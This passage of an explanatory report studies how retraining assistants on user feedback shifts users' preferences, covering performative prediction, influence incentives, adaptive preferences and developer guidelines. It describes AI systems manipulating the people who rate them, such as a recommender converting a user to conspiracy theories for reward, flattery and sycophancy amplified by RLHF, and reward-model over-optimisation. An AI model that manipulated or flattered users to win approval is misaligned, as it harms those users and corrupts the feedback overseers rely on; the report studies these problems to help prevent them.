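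Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that wrongly assumes people are teaching never does better, and can do worse, than one that wrongly takes teachers literally. The proof assumes that the robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, and that people who try to teach do at least as well as people who don't. They also tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some knowing that a learner would see their route. Even when people *were* teaching, the literal robot inferred which colours were safe at least as well as the one that assumed teaching, apparently because people vary in how they teach. Estimating how much each person was teaching didn't help.

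An assistant that assumes users are teaching it might take the absence of a thumbs-down as approval, but most people never rate anything. It is safer to read feedback literally unless there is evidence of a motive behind it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That is a personal requirement rather than a fault in the recipe, so the researchers used a language model to filter out corrections that would not apply to everyone asking the same question. This requires an extra model, which can discard real complaints by mistake.

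Developers could instead make motives easier to interpret by telling users what their ratings do. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends making clear whether feedback will change answers for all users, and warns that people who see no benefit in giving feedback may skip it or give meaningless answers. But an explanation can also change the feedback. In the music experiment, a sentence about likes led people to rate more songs. Developers who add an explanation should therefore not assume that any difference between earlier and later ratings comes only from changes to the assistant.

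## Predicting whether repeated retraining settles

In the running example, users who got 30% validation came to want 45%. If the developers retrain on that answer and move the setting to 45%, users will come to want 30 + 0.5 × 45, or 52.5%. The next rounds give 56.25%, 58.1% and 59.1%. Each round halves the remaining distance to 60%, and the process settles toward that value because people who get 60% want 60%.

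With a different response slope, the same procedure can end somewhere else entirely:

| Response slope | Successive settings (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30, 45, 52.5, 56.25 … | Settles at 60 |
| 0.8 | 30, 54, 73, 89, 100 | Settles at the maximum |
| 1.2 | 30, 66, 100 | Driven to the maximum |
| −0.5 | 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 … | Settles at 20 |
| −1.2 | 30, 0, 30, 0 … | Never settles |

If the formula gives more than 100% or less than 0%, the developers choose the nearest possible setting. At a slope of 1.2, each increase in validation raises demand by more than the increase itself, so validation climbs until it reaches the maximum. At −1.2, users who get 30% tire of validation so much that they want none, and once they get none they want 30% again. Retraining can also settle at an extreme. In this example, any slope of 0.7 or more, including 0.8, ends at 100%.

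### Stable and optimal models

Real models have far more than one setting. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when retraining settles for such models, in the paper that founded the theory of performative prediction. Their main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for all of a model's adjustable numbers. It gives the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. In the running example, θ is just the validating share, and D(θ) is the spread of preferences that users have once they are used to that share.

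A loss measures how badly a model fits one piece of data, z. With squared loss, a user who wants 45% and gets 30% contributes (45 − 30)², or 225. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Developers test for stability by holding that data fixed and checking whether another model would fit it better, but to test for optimality they have to let the data change with each model they consider.

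Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Developers can collect data from current users, retrain, and see whether the model changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data collected after its release gives no reason to change it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that to check optimality, developers would need to know how users would respond to every other model they might have released.

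In the running example, 60% is both stable and optimal. If exposure moves everybody's preference by the same amount, the performative risk of a setting s is (30 + 0.5s − s)² plus a constant for the variation between users, and the squared term is zero at 60. People who had never used the assistant wanted 30%, but a setting of 30% has a higher performative risk because the people who get it come to want 45%. Performative risk measures only how well the assistant fits the users it ends up with, not whether the change was good for them ("Deciding which preferences should count" covers that question).

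Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. Before each toss, a forecaster sees a signal X, which is either +1 or −1, and forecasts a chance of heads of 1/2 + θX. The forecast itself affects the coin, so the real chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. With squared loss:

stable θ = μ / (1 − ε)

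optimal θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)

If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast when the signal is +1 is 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the real chance is then only 77%. This exaggerated forecast has a lower average loss (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining would undo the exaggeration, because heads would come up 77% of the time in the new data. The next forecast would be 77%, and later ones would fall towards 75%.

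An assistant's loss could fall in a similar way if exposure made its users more alike. Suppose the standard deviation of users' preferences is 20 points with no validation and falls steadily to 10 points with constant validation. The stable setting is still 60%, but the optimal one is about 65%. Developers who minimised performative risk would give users more validation than they want even after adapting, because users with similar preferences are easier to fit.

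Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss rises steeply around its lowest point. Without these conditions, they can be far apart. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite worst cases from earlier work in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

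### Why a weak response lets retraining settle

The convergence theorem depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** This is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to shift the points in one set to turn it into the other.
- **Smoothness, β.** This limits how fast the gradient of the loss, its steepness in each direction, can change as the data or the model change. (It has nothing to do with the adaptation speed that Wei and colleagues also call β.)
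- **Strong convexity, γ.** This is the least curvature that the loss can have. A high γ means a loss shaped like a steep bowl, with a clearly defined lowest point.

If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and

distance from the stable model after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × distance at the start

To see why, suppose two models are a distance d apart. Their data then differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore brings the two models closer whenever εβ/γ is below 1. If one of them is already stable, retraining leaves it where it is, so the other moves towards it.

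For squared loss, β and γ are equal and cancel, leaving ε. In the running example, ε is the response slope of 0.5, so the gap halved in every round.

A stable setting can exist even when users' response is too strong for the theorem to apply. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the argument to the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who asked in the 1950s whether a published forecast could still come true. A square graph can show the assistant's setting along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the setting users come to want up the side. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right must cross the diagonal where the two are equal, and at that crossing users want the setting they have. With a slope of −1.2, the crossing is at 13.6%, but retraining never reaches it because the setting jumps back and forth between 0% and 30%.

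Perdomo and colleagues also prove that none of their conditions can be dropped, by constructing for each one a case that violates it and in which retraining never settles. Other systems that violate a condition may still settle, so a developer who finds that εβ/γ is above 1 has no guarantee of settling but can't conclude that retraining will fail to settle. They simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using records of 18,357 people who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. The bank's model settled within a few rounds of retraining when applicants responded weakly, but did not settle when they responded strongly. In a second version, the bank adjusted its model by one small step per round. The model again settled when the response was weak, although every strength they tried was outside the range that their theorem for this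 method covers.

Developers also work with samples, so each survey adds new sampling error. If they survey 100 users each round and individual preferences have a standard deviation of 20 points, each survey's average is typically off by 2 points. With a slope of 0.5, the setting would keep varying around 60% with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. A move from 58% to 61% between releases would not be evidence that users were still adapting.

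### What happens when the response is strong

If retraining fails to find the stable model, there is unlikely to be another efficient method that works in general. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is "PPAD-hard" once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. This makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that, and most computer scientists doubt there is one.

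The problem is hard even with squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model, as in the running example. The more precise an answer the developers want, the closer to 1 the ratio at which the problem becomes hard. For a precision of 0.001 in Anagnostides and colleagues' units, it is already hard at a ratio of 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without relying on any unproved assumption about computing, that a method that learns only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining would turn it into may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

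With one setting and a slope of 1.2, the stable point is easy to find because it is the maximum. The difficulty comes from having many settings that affect each other. The proofs rule out a general method, but they concern the worst cases a mathematician can construct. Real users may not behave anything like those cases, so the proofs don't show that the stable point is hard to find for any particular assistant.

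Developers could try to force εβ/γ below 1 by adding a penalty that makes the loss more sharply curved. With the slope of 1.2, adding the square of the setting to the loss makes the best setting half of what users ask for, and retraining settles at 37.5%. But users who get 37.5% want 75%, so the setting is stable only under the altered loss. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such a penalty can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

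### Mixing several models

The convergence theorem assumes that responses have no sudden jumps, but some do. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help. A tiny change in a prediction near the cutoff can therefore greatly change a pupil's real chance of graduating.

An assistant's users might also respond abruptly. For example, they might want constant validation when the assistant validates them at most half the time, but none when it validates them more often. Then no validation rate is stable, and ordinary retraining alternates between 0% and 100%.

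Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting developers keep several models and choose among them at random. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that a mixture of all the versions released so far approaches stability if the developers train with a "no-regret" method, one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest, is enough. In the example of abrupt users, the settings would then be 0, 100, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50 and 57%, approaching 50%.

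The proof requires no assumption about how people respond. A no-regret method's guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing each model, so it also holds when users react to the latest release.

However, the guarantee can hold even when users are never satisfied, as in this example. At 50% they want 100%, and at 57% they want none. The mixture is nearly stable only because no other fixed setting would have fitted the record much better. A developer could correctly report that retraining had stabilised while every user was about 50 points away from what they wanted.

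The number of releases needed is also an obstacle. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce it to roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the logarithm of the precision wanted. They also show that in the worst case no method can do much better at high precision. This is practical for a model with a handful of parameters, but not for a language model with billions, because they estimate that a large platform might manage a few dozen releases a year.

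The same paper shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture produces a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo call the original theory's restrictions on how far models influence data "patently false in practice", citing evidence from education, medicine and online search. The evidence for assistants is less clear. The crude slope of 0.08 from Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial is far below 1, but it may not hold for longer use.

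### Users who remember earlier versions

In the basic theory the population has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, people react to each model as if it were the first that anyone had deployed. This may suit drivers choosing a route from today's traffic forecast, but tastes take time to change. Farina and Perdomo discuss a rule from earlier work by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in which the population moves part of the way in each round:

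data now = (1 − a) × data in the last round + a × data the current model would eventually produce

Let a be 0.2 in the running example, with the slope still 0.5. Users who start out wanting 30% and get 30% want 33% after one round, instead of 45%. The first three rounds of retraining give settings of 33%, 35.7% and 38.1%. The setting still approaches 60%, but takes 18 rounds instead of three to come within five points of it.

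Developers can easily mistake such slow adaptation for weak adaptation. If they measured the slope after one round, they would find that 30 points of exposure had raised preferences by 3 points, a slope of 0.1. They would expect retraining to settle at 30 / (1 − 0.1), or about 33%, when it will settle at 60%. Frequent releases make this mistake more likely, because people have less time to adapt in each round. A company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, could see almost no response from users between versions and still change their preferences a lot over a year.

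Memory prevents some of the problems in the table. With a slope of −1.2 and the same a, the setting falls smoothly to 13.6% instead of swinging between 0% and 30%. But memory only delays a runaway. With a slope of 1.2, the setting still reaches 100%, after nine rounds of retraining instead of two.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result to populations that respond in any way to the whole history of releases. A no-regret method still produces a sequence of models that performs, on average, at least as well as any single fixed model would have on the same data. This guarantee covers only the models' average performance over the whole period, so people's preferences may never stop changing.

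### From one setting to a language model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply the theory to the usual way of training assistants. The reward model, which takes the place of θ, shapes the assistant, and people then compare the assistant's answers, so the data depend on the reward model. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the assistant, so the data are generally not ε-sensitive and the convergence theorem does not apply.

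A calculation with two possible answers shows how large the change can be. Suppose the starting version gives answers A and B equally often, and w is the weight of the penalty for departing from it. The best possible assistant then gives answer A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / w))

Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001. At that weight, if answer A leads by 0.0005, the best possible assistant gives it 99.3% of the time. If retraining the reward model turned that lead into a deficit of the same size, the assistant would give A 0.7% of the time. With a weight of 1, the same change would leave both answers very close to 50%, but the assistant would also learn very little from people's choices. Real training stops well short of the best possible assistant, so actual swings would be smaller.

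Stable mixtures may not help either, because conversations have several turns. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies settings in which a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, affects both the rewards and what happens next. For an assistant, what happens next would include the user's reply. Mandal constructs a case in which, whatever the mixture, some other policy would do clearly better. Mixtures can still reach a weaker, "local" stability, in which no small adjustment would help. Mandal guarantees something near full stability only by limiting how much the choice of policy can alter what happens next, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the interaction gets longer. The analysis also assumes that people respond to the policy they actually get, whereas a user who met a different version of an assistant every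 day would presumably respond to the mixture as a whole.

Without a guarantee, the remaining evidence is experimental. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of the procedure on a small language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. In each round, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a small reward model on its choices. They could then see when the language model was over-optimising, which means scoring well on the small reward model but badly on the large one.

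In the first round, the assistant's score with the simulated raters fell below zero when training moved it far from its starting version. By the fourth round, an assistant restarted from the original version each time kept a positive score even at that distance. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the simulated raters' scores narrowed with each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and none eliminated over-optimisation entirely.

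The choice of what to carry over between rounds mattered a lot. The best results came from fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the assistant from its original version. An assistant that continued from its latest version over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a point between the original and latest versions worked better, but did not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong. The starting point therefore made a large difference over four rounds, whereas in the convergence theorem it does not affect where retraining ends. Four rounds are too few to know where each method would have ended.

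These results are encouraging about only half of the problem. The simulated raters never changed, so their response slope was zero, but the answers they compared changed between rounds. Real users' standards can change, so the gap could also narrow because people had come to want what the reward model rewards.

When people adapt, pooling the data from all rounds slows the approach to the end point but doesn't change the end point itself. In the original running example, with a slope of 0.5 and no memory, suppose the developers set the assistant to the average of every survey so far, starting with the survey of new users. The first four settings are 30%, 37.5%, 41.3% and 43.6%. After nine rounds of retraining the assistant is at about 49%, compared with 59.9% when the developers use only the latest survey. The end point is still 60%, because the answers of people who had never used the assistant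 become a smaller and smaller share of the pool. To change the end point, the developers would have to keep that share from shrinking, as discussed in "Changing the data and the training objective".

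## Deciding which preferences should count

Before using the assistant in the running example, people wanted 30% of its replies to validate them. After enough retraining, they get 60% and want 60% ("Predicting whether repeated retraining settles" has the calculation). The developers could serve either preference. A better survey won't help them choose, because both figures correctly describe what people wanted at the time.

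The same conflict can arise for a single user. In another part of Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what Alice wants now or do what she earlier asked it not to do.

### When the reward itself can change

Researchers usually model a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the system chooses an action, which earns a reward and affects the situation at the next step, and training favours strategies that collect the most total reward. The reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which determines the reward function. An action can then change θ as well as the outside world, so a person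 may reward the same reply differently today and next month.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which earns 0. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one earns −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and from then on each one earns +100. If the system collects Bob's own evaluation at every step, converting him earns

total reward over n steps = −100 + 100 × (n − 1)

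This is 0 over two steps and 100 over three, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by converting Bob. Nobody has to intend this, because Bob's change of mind is just another effect of the system's actions, and training finds whatever earns the most reward.

An influence incentive is a reward that training gives a system for changing the people who judge it. Under Carroll and colleagues' formal definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal strategy for it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This broad definition covers good influence, such as teaching, as well as changes that are only a side effect of the best strategy.

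Developers who assume that preferences are fixed write their objective as a sum of rewards, without specifying whose evaluation they mean or when. But feedback always comes from someone at a particular time. A recommender system trained on clicks gets it from people as they are when they click, so in practice it has the objective that led to Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues study this objective in a simple class of cases, where one action changes a person permanently. They prove that it creates an influence incentive if the changed person can be made to give a higher average reward than the unchanged one and the system plans far enough ahead. When developers assume fixed preferences, the way they happen to collect feedback therefore determines which preferences the system serves.

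### Eight objectives in the running example

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts. The table applies them to the running example. It assumes that a user's dissatisfaction is the square of the gap between the share of validation they want and the share they get, and that having no assistant is as bad as having one that never validates.

| Whose evaluation counts | Objective | Validating share it favours |
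|---|---|---|
| The present self | Real-time reward | 60% in the long run |
| The present self, without looking ahead | Myopic reward | 30%, then 45%, and on towards 60% |
| The present self, with no influence permitted | Constrained real-time reward | 0% |
| The initial self | Initial reward | 30% |
| The final self | Final reward | 60% |
| The self who would have developed without the AI | Natural shifts reward | 30% |
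| Every self the person could become | ParetoUD | Anything from 30% to 60% |
| One self that developers consider correct | Privileged reward | Whatever that self wants |

Bob's conversion shows what can go wrong when the present self decides. A myopic system can't plan a conversion that takes several steps to pay off, but it can still change people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement at first but later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click ignores that later effect. Forbidding influence altogether is too restrictive. In the running example, any validation shifts people's preferences, so a system following the constrained objective gives them none, although even new users want 30%.

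An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can keep those preferences from changing. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy thought patterns. It will go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining may not help, because if the chatbot has kept Charlie from changing, it will learn the same preferences from his new feedback. Serving a person's initial preferences can also change what they want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he then hates being a poet. By his original standards, the assistant should still keep encouraging him.

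The final self is probably the worst judge of the eight, because a system can earn approval for anything if it can change the person into someone who approves. In Bob's case this takes one step, because once converted he is glad to have seen the conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles optimising for the final self's approval. People compare answers after reading them, so they may prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides information from them.

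The natural shifts objective lets people develop as they would have without the AI. If a fashion for validation would have raised everyone's preference to 35% anyway, the objective would favour 35%. But it misses any improvement that only the AI could bring, and can still produce influence that the person comes to regret. The would-be poet keeps his ambition if the assistant leaves him alone, so this objective also favours pushing him into poetry.

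ParetoUD allows a strategy only if all of a person's possible selves, each defined by a reward function the person could come to have, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then excludes any of these strategies if an alternative would be better for one self and no worse for the others. Bob's two selves disagree so completely that the system may only do nothing.

In the running example, ParetoUD has the opposite problem. It permits every setting from 30% to 60%, because every self prefers each of them to the baseline of having no assistant. If the developers instead used the 30% assistant they already run as the baseline, that choice would settle the question, since the self who wants 30% would lose from any change and only 30% would qualify.

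The privileged objective avoids these problems if developers know which reward function is right, such as the one a person would have without cognitive biases. They can't determine this from the mathematics. Bob's numbers would fit equally well a case in which he hated his first training run but came to love running, and most people would then want a coach to keep pushing him.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately very simple, so they show that each objective can fail, but not that it would fail for a particular assistant. The researchers are also fairly hopeful, since people often manage to help their friends in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

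### How a preference came about

Philosophers have argued about changed preferences for much longer, and many think that a preference's history matters as well as its content. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because they adjust to what is available without the person noticing. If people want little because they can get little, satisfying their wants is a poor measure of how well a society treats them. A user who no longer wants criticism after a year with an assistant that never offers any may have developed an adaptive preference.

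One objection is that it is often sensible to adjust one's wishes to one's circumstances. Someone who takes up swimming after a knee injury and comes to love it is not deceived, and discounting their pleasure would be insulting. Donald Bruckner argues along these lines in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), and proposes to separate good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them. Elster can accept much of this, because he distinguishes adaptive preferences from those that people deliberately cultivate or acquire by learning. Someone who has tried both options and learned which is better should keep their preference when both become available again, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes if he could reach them.

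Developers could use this as a test by offering long-term users a more critical version and seeing who takes it up. They should only offer it, because switching everybody to it for a month would itself be exposure, and in the running example preferences would then fall whether or not people had learned anything from the validation.

Elster's test works best when the earlier and later selves disagree about something both have tried, but with some choices only the later self has tried the outcome. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He came to approve of preferences he had not wanted to acquire. His happiness doesn't settle which preferences should count, because his approval is a product of the decision,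 just as the converted Bob's approval is a product of his conversion.

Ullmann-Margalit also describes drifting, in which people go through such a transformation in small steps without ever facing it as a decision. This fits the running example better than parenthood does, because nobody decides to become someone who wants 60% validation.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people what they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about, so people can't choose rationally by imagining how much they will enjoy the result. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire, which all your friends have accepted and now recommend. Critics reply that people can rely on evidence about how others fared. Paul answers that doing so in such a personal choice means giving up one's own point of view, and that vampires' enthusiasm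 may show only that vampires like being vampires. This answer seems strong for the choice to become a parent but weaker for the choice of an assistant's tone. People already know what agreement and criticism are like, so evidence about how earlier users fared should help them a good deal.

Richard Pettigrew's response, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, summarise, is to give weight to past, present and future selves together. In the running example, suppose the self who wants 30% and the self whom the assistant will produce count equally. With squared dissatisfaction, the developers would minimise

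(s − 30)² + (30 + 0.5s − s)²

The best setting is 36%. At that setting the later self wants 48%, so the setting is 6 points from what the earlier self wants and 12 points from what the later self wants. It is well below 45%, the midpoint of 30% and 60%, because a lower setting also lowers what the later self wants, and so disappoints them less than it would if their preference were fixed. If the later self counts three times as much, the best setting rises to about 43%. Someone has to choose these weights, and a developer choosing them for millions of users has much less right to do so than a person choosing them for their own life.

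### Endorsement on informed reflection

Another approach is to ask what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought about them calmly. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton defines a person's good roughly as what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of media platforms uses a simpler version, in which the user's reflective preferences are right and their impulsive ones are wrong. That is reasonable for someone who watches four more videos than they meant to, but it is less safe as a general rule. People who reflect may report what they think they ought to want, such as reading Tolstoy, when they may be better off with a detective novel.

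The stronger objection is that the person who reflects has already changed. The converted Bob can think about conspiracy theories for as long as he likes and still endorse them. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) suggests a reply, which is to ask whether the person would have resisted the process that gave them the preference if they had been paying attention to it. This is the reason to tell users how an assistant influenced them before asking again what they want, as suggested in "Measuring how much an assistant changes its users".

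Developers should usually act on a preference that users still hold after such an explanation. If users understand that months of agreement from the assistant raised their preference from 30% to 60%, and they still want 60%, developers would need a very good reason to overrule them. One such reason would be harm to other people, such as the friend who seems at fault whenever the assistant validates the user. Another would be evidence that users are worse off by their own account. Still holding the preference after the explanation is not conclusive either, because the assistant may also have changed how users judge the process.

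Developers can partly guard against this by asking people, before they use the assistant, what changes in their preferences they would accept. Suppose most say they would accept coming to want 45% but not 60%. The developers could then set the assistant to 30%, which moves people to 45%, and leave it there. People may predict badly how they will feel, but the assistant won't yet have influenced their answers. Carroll and colleagues' formalism can't directly express preferences about these changes, because its reward functions evaluate the system's actions, not the change from one reward function to another.

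### Limiting change without preventing it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that influence is normal and unavoidable, and propose limits on it. They want a system to improve people's wellbeing subject to several constraints. One is that it must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want, which would forbid soothing Alice with false claims about her diet. Another, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast a system may shift preferences. It compares people's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

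Δ(t) = distance between expected preferences at time t with the system and with the baseline

sum of Δ(t) over the whole period ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Here B is a total budget for influence. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on speed, but as written it limits how far people may be from the baseline at any time, so a system could move them the whole permitted distance at once. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each Δ(t) with the one before.

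The running example shows how much these limits depend on the numbers. If the baseline is no validation, people would keep wanting validation 30% of the time. With δ at 10 points, the assistant could validate at most 20% of the time, because every 10 points of exposure shift preferences by 5. Giving new users the 30% they ask for would shift their preferences by 15 points, which is over the limit. The budget is even stricter, because a steady shift of 15 points uses 15 points of it every period. A budget of 150 would run out after ten periods, even though people's preferences had stopped moving long before.

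Kanwal and Tran do not specify a baseline and say it should depend on the setting. For an educational assistant, it might be what a human tutor would have done. They also concede that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. A cap that protects people from manipulation could also stop an assistant from helping someone stop wanting cigarettes.

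Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worry about a different danger, an assistant that keeps people as they were. In their model a user's values move towards those that suit current social conditions, at a rate w. The assistant keeps a running record of the user's values, which it updates at a rate λ, and it pulls the user towards this record with strength α. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, the record ends up v/λ behind the user, and the user's lag behind conditions is

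lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With the default parameter values (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, and α and λ both 0.1), the lag for a user without social contacts is 0.08, twice what it would be without an assistant. If the assistant updated its record ten times more slowly, the lag would be 0.44. In simulations of 1,000 users, populations also took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions when the assistant's pull was stronger. Recovery times rose most sharply when a strong pull was combined with slow updating.

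Users in the model may not notice the problem, because they decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches their own values. If the assistant and their values are out of date in the same way, they keep trusting it. When social norms follow what people value, users whose values change slowly can also slow change in the norms, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation".

These results come from equations and simulations, with no data from people. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that one set of values is best for current conditions, so movement towards it is an improvement by definition. They say they aren't making ethical prescriptions, and the model can't show whether a particular change in someone's values is worthwhile.

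The two proposals conflict less than they appear to, because Kanwal and Tran's baseline can change over time. If people would have changed without the assistant, the baseline changes with them, so an assistant that holds them back moves them away from it. In Tomašev and colleagues' default case, the assistant adds 0.04 to the lag, so a cap below 0.04 would forbid it. An objective that serves only the initial self would not prevent this added lag.

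Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant could reduce the lag by updating its record of the user faster. That works in their basic model because the assistant pulls people only towards their own past, and the pull disappears once the record catches up. The assistant in the running example also pulls people towards agreement, so developers who update it more often on users' latest preferences will reach 60% sooner. Before choosing how fast to update, developers need to compare users with people who don't use their assistant, to find out whether it mostly pulls people towards their past or in a new direction.

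### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two large developers have published rules on these questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, to avoid flattery, and not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance where this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but probably does if they have said they want to improve their skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

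Askell and colleagues say an assistant should be engaging in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Session lengths alone would not reveal whether an assistant meets this standard, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model.

OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that leaves people less able to decide without it would fall short of this value, even if they liked it.

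The new Spec also addresses the gap between what people want now and what they might want after thinking about it. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against both optimising for immediate approval and having a model privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it and help them think it over. It should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI had given a related reason for having models follow instructions in March 2026, saying that if models did only what the company thought good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

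Both companies reject flattery and paternalism, but they use reflection differently. Anthropic asks Claude to judge which kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection, and accepts some risk that Claude will judge wrongly. OpenAI asks its models to prompt users to reflect and leave the conclusion to them, which carries less risk of paternalism but depends on users being willing to reflect. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

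A gradual change in taste is one of those difficult cases, because no single conversation looks like the angry email. On reflection, the user may endorse each validating reply but not the effect of a year of them. Memory could make this change easier or harder to notice. OpenAI's new guidance covers how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a user prefers. If those memories begin after the user has adapted, they will record a taste for agreement as simply what the user likes. The developers can compare users over months and with people who have never used the assistant, so they are responsible for noticing the drift and deciding which preferences the next round of training should serve.

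## What training on user ratings teaches an assistant

An assistant trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will learn whatever earns a thumbs-up, even if its developers want it to serve the preferences that users would endorse on reflection. Good advice can earn a thumbs-up, but so can flattery, a concealed mistake, or a reply that changes what the user wants. The rating is the same in each case, so training reinforces them all equally.

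Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories showed that an influence incentive can arise without anyone intending it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that such an incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because training may be too short, or the data too limited, for the system to learn to manipulate. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating what people write, so ratings aren't the only source of the problem.

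### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a narrow form of it, agreement with a user's false belief, and work out when training on a reward model makes it more common. For the best possible assistant, their result amounts to

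odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of exp(score / w) for agreeing answers) / (average of exp(score / w) for correcting answers)

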